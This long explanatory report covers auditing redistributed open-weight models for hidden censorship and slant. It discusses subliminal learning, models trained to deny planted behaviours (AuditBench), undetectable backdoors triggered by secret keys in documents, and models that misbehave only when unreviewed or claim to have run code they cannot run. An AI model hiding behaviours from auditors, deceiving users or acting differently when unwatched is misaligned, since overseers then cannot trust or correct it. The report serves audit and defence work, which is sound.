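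Sixteen of the 17 models had a gap of 10 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored −0.2 and Google's Gemini Decision 1 scored 5.1. Eight vendors are unlikely to have added the same bias independently, so Qwen is the most likely source. Hirundo also modified only the Qwen part of each model, and the gap in those sixteen fell by 46 to 82 per cent.

Leybovich concludes that the bias comes from Qwen and not from the vendors' own data, but the results suggest that the vendors matter too.

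| Qwen base | Decision model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Cloudflare's clef | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Perplexity's pplx-decider-v1.2 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | vLLM Semantic Router's d3 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Base Labs' joey-1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | StartLux Labs' 2B model | 11.0 |

Models built on the same base had very different gaps. Hirundo ran each model with its vendor's own setup, so the differences may come from the settings. If they don't, some vendors' training must have strengthened or weakened the bias. Leybovich suggests that the layer AutoTrust adds to Qwen may carry some of the bias. Testing the unmodified Qwen bases on the same pairs, with one setup for all models, would help show how much each vendor contributed.

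### Distillation from another model

In distillation, a student model is trained on answers written by a teacher model. In July 2026 CTGT tested whether a student picks up its teacher's censorship when the training data is unrelated to the censored subject. Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, a summary by cgorlla on the forum Hacker News, describes the test. CTGT wrote 152 matched pairs of prompts, each with one about China and one about a comparable subject elsewhere. For example, it paired the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine.

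The four judge models' censorship scores had a correlation of 0.948 with 96 human scores. On the 76 political pairs, DeepSeek's gap was 45 points, but every student's gap was within one point of its American base model's.

In an example from Semafor, researchers asked about detention camps for Uyghurs. DeepSeek's answer was that there was no evidence the camps existed, whereas the student's answer was that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

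Readers on Hacker News raised two objections. One was that the training data contained no China-sensitive content. A reader compared this to training a model on forestry and then checking it for political censorship. CTGT replied that it had excluded such content on purpose, to test whether a teacher model's behavior spreads through unrelated data. If the data had included evasive answers about China, the student model could have copied them.

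The design is reasonable, but the experiment shows only that these finance examples didn't make GPT-OSS evasive about China. It was also small, with 220 training prompts, according to a passage a reader quoted from CTGT's report. The data for Harbour-8B-Finance probably mentions the state-owned bank many times, so CTGT's result offers the pension fund little reassurance.

A student model can acquire its teacher's censorship when it is trained on a broad range of the teacher's answers. DeepSeek made R1-70B by training a Llama model on answers from the full DeepSeek-R1, and R1-70B then refused political questions that the original Llama model answered. CrowdStrike found that R1-70B also had nearly all of the full model's coding biases, and that they were often stronger. However, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that R1-70B made far fewer false statements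 than R1, possibly because Llama was uncensored. A student may therefore inherit only some of its teacher's restrictions.

### Subliminal learning

The other objection was that DeepSeek and GPT-OSS had different origins. This matters because of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. In the original experiments, a teacher with a preference for owls generated only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers developed the same preference, even after researchers had filtered out any references to owls. The effect appeared only between models of the same family, probably because they started from the same weights.

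A toy model with three weights, a, b and c, all equal to 1, shows why shared starting weights could matter. The model answers number questions with a + b, and b alone determines how frank it is about politics.

1. A developer makes the teacher less frank by lowering b from 1 to −1. Its answer to number questions falls from 2 to 0 as a side effect.
2. A student starts from the original weights and learns to give the teacher's answer of 0. Training lowers a and b equally, because both affect the answer equally, until both are 0.
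3. The student's frankness, b, has fallen from 1 to 0, although it saw only numbers.

A student with a different origin might answer number questions with a + c. Learning the answer 0 would then lower a and c but leave b unchanged, so the student would remain as frank as before. A similar mechanism could operate in real models, which have billions of weights. When a student has the same starting weights as its teacher, imitating the teacher on any subject tends to pull the student towards all the teacher's changes, including those that affect other subjects.

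Subliminal learning can also spread harmful behaviour. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at various strengths, used them as teachers and trained students only on harmless data. They then tested the students on 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. Both teachers passed the behaviour to their students, but the effect of steering strength differed between them. With Llama-2 there was a sharp threshold.

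CTGT's student models came from a different family than the teacher, so current research would predict little or no subliminal learning, as cgorlla acknowledges. The company plans to repeat the test with a Chinese teacher and a student of Chinese origin, such as Qwen, where it considers the effect most likely. Staunstrup (2026) reports in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* on research suggesting that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can inherit some of its silence on sensitive subjects. Both findings could be right if the training data or the relationship between the models differed.

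An auditor who finds no political examples in a dataset cannot rule out the teacher model that wrote the answers as the source of the suppression. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated how Google's Gemini had acquired unwanted traits, such as confusion about the date, from fine-tuning. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed a trait, but deleting the prompts did not. They do not know which features of the answers carried the traits, and they list subliminal learning as one of seven possible explanations.

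The same swap could help the pension fund if the republisher supplies its prompts and names the teacher. The analyst could have a frank model rewrite the answers, train a separate copy of Harbour-8B on each version, and ask both copies about the bank. If only the copy trained on the original teacher's answers is vague, those answers are the likely cause. The independence tests that compare hidden units can also show whether the teacher and Harbour-8B share an origin. If they do, even answers that never mention the bank are suspect.

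### Removing the suspected cause

Another way to investigate a cause is to remove it and see whether the effect disappears. Hirundo tried this on Qwen3-Coder in October 2026, after finding that the security of the code the model wrote varied with the client named in the prompt.

Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, reports two gaps in the original model besides the 11-point gap between apps for US and Chinese defence contractors. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for neutral clients. When the prompt also asked for secure code, 74 per cent of the US contractor's apps were open to attack, compared with 59 per cent for neutral clients.

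Hirundo then used further training to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and repeated the experiment. None of the three gaps remained statistically significant, and the modified model performed about as well as the original on ten other coding tasks. Luria argues that this proves that the vulnerability is in the weights and that removing the political alignment removes the vulnerability.

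The original experiment had already shown that the weights must be involved. Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the client's name, so no service could have tampered with the code. The removal experiment was needed only for the claim about political alignment, for which the evidence is weaker.

A gap can stop being statistically significant without having closed. Each model wrote 190 apps for the US contractor and 190 for the Chinese one. At that sample size, the original gap of 11 points has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The change in the gap between models has a larger standard error, about 7 points. Even if the modified model's gap were zero, the change would be only about 1.6 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large about 12 per cent of the time. The loss of all three gaps together is stronger evidence, but Hirundo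 would have to test the changes directly to show how much stronger.

The extra training may also have changed more than the model's politics, perhaps by making it less sensitive to client names in general. Hirundo suggests that the one remaining difference, between US defence contractors and neutral clients, reflects the type of organisation, not its country. Hirundo could test for a general loss of sensitivity to names by giving another copy the same amount of training to remove something unrelated, such as a preference for certain sports teams. If that also closed the gaps, political alignment would not be the explanation.

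The experiment is also limited because it tested one model on one task, and because Hirundo publishes the modified model, as Interpretic did with its own Qwen measurements. Other companies have reported similar effects, which makes a real effect more plausible. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1's rate of vulnerable code rose from 19 to 27.2 per cent when the client was an industrial control system in Tibet. But CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of client and place, and Lawfare suspects it of highlighting particularly bad results.

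### Why none of these tests establishes intent

Even if Hirundo had shown that political training caused the insecure code, that would not prove Alibaba intended it. Hirundo acknowledges in its appendix that the study cannot establish whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as an explanation, in which training on one subject unexpectedly changes behaviour elsewhere. R1 may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which led it to write worse code when they appeared.

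The same problem arises with Harbour-8B-Finance. The bank may have paid the republisher to protect its reputation. The republisher's lawyers may have deleted allegations about the bank for fear of a libel suit, or an engineer may have used a cautious teacher model without reading its answers. All of these could produce the same weights, and then no test of the weights or the model's answers could tell them apart.

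Laws can provide evidence of a motive. China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites subversion of state power. They exempt research and applications that offer no service to the public in mainland China, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no provision specifically about publishing weights. A developer might still train one model for both its domestic service and open release, so that the published weights carry the restrictions the service needs. The law makes deliberate political training more likely in general, but doesn't show why a particular model avoids a particular subject.

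Evidence of intent has to come from people and records, such as instructions to the workers who wrote the training examples, earlier versions of the dataset, or messages between the republisher and the bank. If earlier versions show that someone rewrote only the passages about the state-owned bank's bad loans, the suppression was unlikely to be an accident. Without such evidence, the analyst can report that the finance model became evasive about the bank after the weights left Harbour-8B's developer, but should not accuse the republisher of censoring it.

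## How much a clean result proves

Suppose the analyst asks Harbour-8B-Finance and Harbour-8B matched questions about the mining company, compares the two models' weights and activations, and finds nothing suspicious. How reassuring this is depends on the tests' sensitivity (the share of altered models they catch) and their false-alarm rate (the share of unaltered models they wrongly flag).

To measure these rates, researchers need models whose alterations they already know. Republishers rarely disclose their alterations, so researchers plant behaviours in models and check which methods find them. They call these test models "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology.

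### AuditBench

*AuditBench* planted each of 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many answers. Others appear only in certain contexts, and three of these resemble suppression or slant: favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, expressing scepticism of regulation when asked about particular AI laws, and withholding information from users who might harm animals.

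Half of the 56 models learned their behaviour from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents describing a fictional model that behaved this way. The researchers then trained all of them to deny it. To create the training examples, an automated interrogator drew confessions from a model acting as if it had the behaviour, and another model rewrote the answers so that they revealed nothing. Some of the models were trained only to imitate the rewritten answers. The rest were trained with a method called KTO, which also treats the original confessions as examples to avoid, and they confessed less often.

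An investigating agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then had to identify each behaviour. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if a judge model accepted any of them. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
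| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The way a model was trained mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group, models trained on documents and taught to imitate the rewritten denials. Its success rate fell to 22.2 per cent on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On this group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and the best tool beat plain chat by only 2.1 points. As with rank truncation, the result for models trained on conversations is probably the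 better guide to censorship.

The agent caused some of the failures. In two-thirds of the runs where it had the raw-text tool but no helper, it never used the tool. Steering towards honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one or an experienced person might do better.

AuditBench cannot be used to measure a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which uses the same investigator, notes that the investigator is told in its instructions that the model may contain a hidden behaviour. The investigator gets no credit for a vague conclusion such as "the model seems biased", but it is not penalised for wrong guesses. It would presumably still produce ten guesses if given an unaltered model.

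### Are the test models too easy?

AuditBench acknowledges that narrow training may make its models easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, mixing a little unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces that narrow training leaves, which supports this worry.

Diluting the training can weaken the behaviour as well as its traces. On Llama 3.2 1B, adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents removed nearly all of the trace, but the model also learned the planted false facts less well. Using fewer training documents had the same two effects on Qwen3 1.7B. However, a slant that is hard to detect could still matter, because the behaviour doesn't always fade with the traces. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary chats into training on harmful financial, medical and sports advice, the traces weakened but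 most of the harmful behaviour survived. Some traces remained, and an agent that could see them still did better than one with 50 prompts and no activation results.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the effect of dilution is less predictable than this suggests. They trained 61 models of about a billion weights to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to read from activations in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about as hard in four.

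The source of the training data had a larger effect. The main test used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3 per cent of the time in student models trained on those models' answers. When the researchers mixed the quirk into the developer's own training on better and worse answers, so that it was one of many things the model learned, the rate was 10.8 per cent.

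Both harder cases resemble what a republisher might do. The training answers for Harbour-8B-Finance may have come from another model, and the evasive ones may have been a few hundred among tens of thousands about company filings. In AuditBench's conversations, half of the examples demonstrated the behaviour. Finding nothing in the finance model's weights or activations is therefore weaker evidence than the published success rates suggest. Dilution affects matched questions less, because they measure the evasion itself. If the trained model is evasive, asking about the right company often enough will reveal it.

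Test models can also be unrealistically hard to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models trained to follow a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car. The training had reduced their chat quality to 85.7 per cent of the original model's. After gentler retraining, the models that recovered the most general ability also tended to become the easiest to read with one common tool. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data, which made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Minder and colleagues, however, recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Because there is no agreed way to build a realistic test model, a detection method should have to work on several kinds.

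Mistakes in building the test models can distort results too. An error in AuditBench's KTO data taught some models to write the user's next message after their own answer. The researchers found this in a fifth of the transcripts they checked, then corrected the data and retrained the models.

Models with censorship that no researcher planted, such as the Qwen models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, avoid these problems. But outsiders don't have a complete list of what the developer trained them to suppress, so nobody can count everything an audit missed.

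### Alterations that no efficient test can find

Some doubt would remain even with better test models, because some planted behaviours are provably undetectable under certain assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing it very slightly. The model looks ordinary to anyone without the key.

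"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" contains two proofs, which differ in what the auditor can see. The first covers an auditor who can only send inputs and read the outputs. In that case, a dishonest supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that finding even one input on which the altered and original models disagree is as hard as forging a digital signature. The proof assumes that no efficient method of forgery exists, and the signatures on model files depend on the same kind of assumption.

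The second result covers auditors who have the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any algorithm whose running time stays manageable as the model grows. The supplier follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so repeating the training with the same random numbers would give a perfect match. The researchers suggest that the person checking the work, or a group of independent servers, should supply the random numbers instead.

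Neither result is about language models. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended the second to deep networks and language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, but needed stronger assumptions. The publisher must first scramble the finished model with a cryptographic technique that conceals how it works, and the language-model version also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The scrambled model would presumably no longer share its parent's architecture, so an auditor comparing the two would at least see that it had been altered. Theorists are still strengthening these results, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a form of concealment that even unlimited computing power could not reliably expose.

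These proofs don't apply to broad slant, because they hold only if the affected inputs are so rare in ordinary use that testing would miss them. Propaganda has to reach people who don't hold a secret key, so it must appear in answers to ordinary questions, and an auditor who asks enough of those questions can find it.

No amount of ordinary questioning would rule out a targeted deception. Harbour-8B-Finance reads documents written by the companies it assesses, and a company that held a key could put the trigger in its own filings.

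Research on defences offers limited help. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows that defence is sometimes possible when the attack has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, but not for models complex enough that their workings can be hidden. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) describes ways to remove a backdoor without finding it, but so far these work only when the correct answers follow fairly simple mathematical patterns.

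### From error rates to a verdict

Even with known error rates, how much a result proves depends on how common alterations are. Nobody has measured how common they are in redistributed models, so the figures here are invented.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 copies (1 per cent) are altered. A test with 90 per cent sensitivity flags 90 of them and misses 10. If its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 unaltered copies and clears the other 9,405. A flagged copy therefore has about a 15 per cent chance of being altered (90 out of 585), and a cleared copy has about a 0.1 per cent chance (10 out of 9,415).

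Now suppose the slant is subtle and the test catches only 30 per cent of altered copies. It flags 30 altered copies along with the same 495 unaltered ones, so the chance that a flagged copy is altered falls to about 6 per cent. It misses the other 70, so the chance that a cleared copy is altered rises to about 0.7 per cent, not much below the initial estimate of 1 per cent.

In this example, the estimated risk for a cleared copy is low mostly because alterations are assumed to be rare. The pension fund has already caught its copy being vague about the state-owned bank, so before testing it might put the chance at 30 per cent that the copy's answers about the mining company were tampered with.

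| Chance of alteration before the test | Sensitivity | Chance if flagged | Chance if cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 30% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 90% | 89% | 4% |
| 30% | 30% | 72% | 24% |

If the test often misses subtle slant, a clean result lowers the fund's estimate only from 30 to 24 per cent. A hub that screens thousands of uploads has trouble with positive results instead, because most of the copies it flags have not been slanted.

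### Measuring the error rates

The analyst can run a trial to estimate error rates, because AuditBench's models and investigator are too different for its rates to apply. *CleanScore* (2026), which tests whether models saw benchmark questions during training, describes such a trial. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 problems chosen at random from those they were auditing and held out another 100 for comparison. Fine-tuning changed the model's scores on everything, often for the worse, so they measured how much more the scores changed on the problems used in training than on the held-out ones.

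The analyst could similarly train several copies of Harbour-8B on company filings, mixing in a few evasive answers about randomly chosen companies. A colleague who doesn't know which companies were chosen then runs the audit. The share of altered copies the colleague catches estimates the audit's sensitivity. Running the same audit on finance fine-tunes that weren't trained to evade questions gives its false-alarm rate.

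Shuffling data is another way to measure false alarms. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) examines audits that search for types of question a model gets wrong unusually often. The researchers randomly reassigned the mistakes among the questions 50,000 times, so any pattern the audit then reported had to be false. They also simulated real patterns of various sizes. To be confirmed 80 per cent of the time, a pattern had to raise the error rate by about 36 percentage points in two of the three set-ups and by about 46 in the third. An audit that searches widely and guards against false alarms can therefore miss large differences.

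### When combining checks helps

A second test can help settle a doubtful result. If a copy has a 15 per cent chance of being altered after one positive test, a second positive test with the same error rates raises that chance to about 77 per cent, provided the two tests' errors are independent.

Checks are often not independent of each other. If two checks use the same judge model, it may misclassify the formal style of company filings as evasion in both, and then the second alarm adds no evidence. Frank found that AI judges reported political framing two to three times as often as people did. A tampered reference model would likewise distort every comparison made with it.

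Shared blind spots also limit what a series of clean results can prove. Suppose ten tests each catch 30 per cent of altered copies. If their errors were independent, together they would catch 97 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But suppose half of the alterations are invisible to every test, and each test catches 60 per cent of the rest. Each test still catches 30 per cent overall, but all ten together catch only half, and adding more tests won't help. Almost no tool did better than plain chat on AuditBench's hardest models, which suggests that the second case is closer to the truth. More tests also mean more false alarms. With ten independent tests, about 40 per cent of unaltered copies would fail at least one.

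Combining checks helps most when they fail on different models. AuditBench's agent identified models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs when it had summaries from Petri, compared with 17 when it used chat alone. But it identified the animal-welfare models in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 using chat alone. An auditor who ran both investigations separately would do better across these two behaviours than one who ran only one of them.

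*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different kind of check. The auditor fine-tunes the suspect model and a control on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but lets the training change only a small random share of the weights. If the suspect model already has the behaviour in some hidden situation, it learns to show it in all situations sooner than the control does.

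They tried this on five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting techniques could not distinguish these models from harmless controls, but training 5 per cent of the weights separated all five pairs. The method also worked on a fault nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. Training 5 per cent of an adapter's weights on this behaviour had 64 per cent of the effect of training all of them. Training 5 per cent on angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in the model, had no effect.

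The method requires the auditor to suspect a particular behaviour, but not to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit, so its error rates remain unknown. An auditor can find out how much this or any other check adds by running every check on the same altered and unaltered copies and counting the altered ones that they all miss.

### Wording an audit report

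An audit report should show what the auditor tested and what the test could have missed. If the fund found no sign of evasion about the mining company, it could write the following, replacing the invented figures with its own.

> The fund compared Harbour-8B-Finance (4-bit GGUF file, hash in Annex A) with Harbour-8B, after verifying the developer's signature on Harbour-8B and quantising it to 4 bits by the same method. In November 2026 it asked both models 200 matched pairs of questions about debts, accidents and lawsuits at the mining company and comparable companies, putting each question ten times in English and ten times in German. A judge model scored the answers without labels showing which model wrote them, and two people checked a random sample. Both models were scored on how much more evasive they were about the mining company than about comparable companies, and this difference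 was 2 percentage points greater for the finance model than for Harbour-8B (95 per cent confidence interval: −5 to 9). In a trial on copies of Harbour-8B, the same procedure caught 18 of 20 that avoided most questions about a company, but only 6 of 20 that left out only some unfavourable facts. It wrongly flagged 2 of 40 ordinary fine-tunes. The fund therefore found no evidence that the finance model is more evasive than Harbour-8B about the mining company under these conditions, though the test could have missed subtle omissions. The result does not cover other topics, languages, precisions or versions, behaviour that depends on a secret trigger, or any slant the two models share.

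The report should give the counts from the trial as well as percentages, because small trials are imprecise. Two false alarms in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 17 per cent. The fund should also report its findings about the state-owned bank alongside this result, or readers may think the whole model passed.

A report of a clean result should avoid calling the model "uncensored" or "neutral". *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes its findings on political content as a property of the model measured against particular reference models and texts, not as a judgement of the model. The researchers published only aggregate results, partly because releasing the prompts could endanger collaborators with ties to countries where the topics are sensitive, but outsiders can request the prompts for a documented audit. An auditor with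 similar concerns could publish a hash of the prompt list so that a trusted reviewer could later confirm that the list had not changed.
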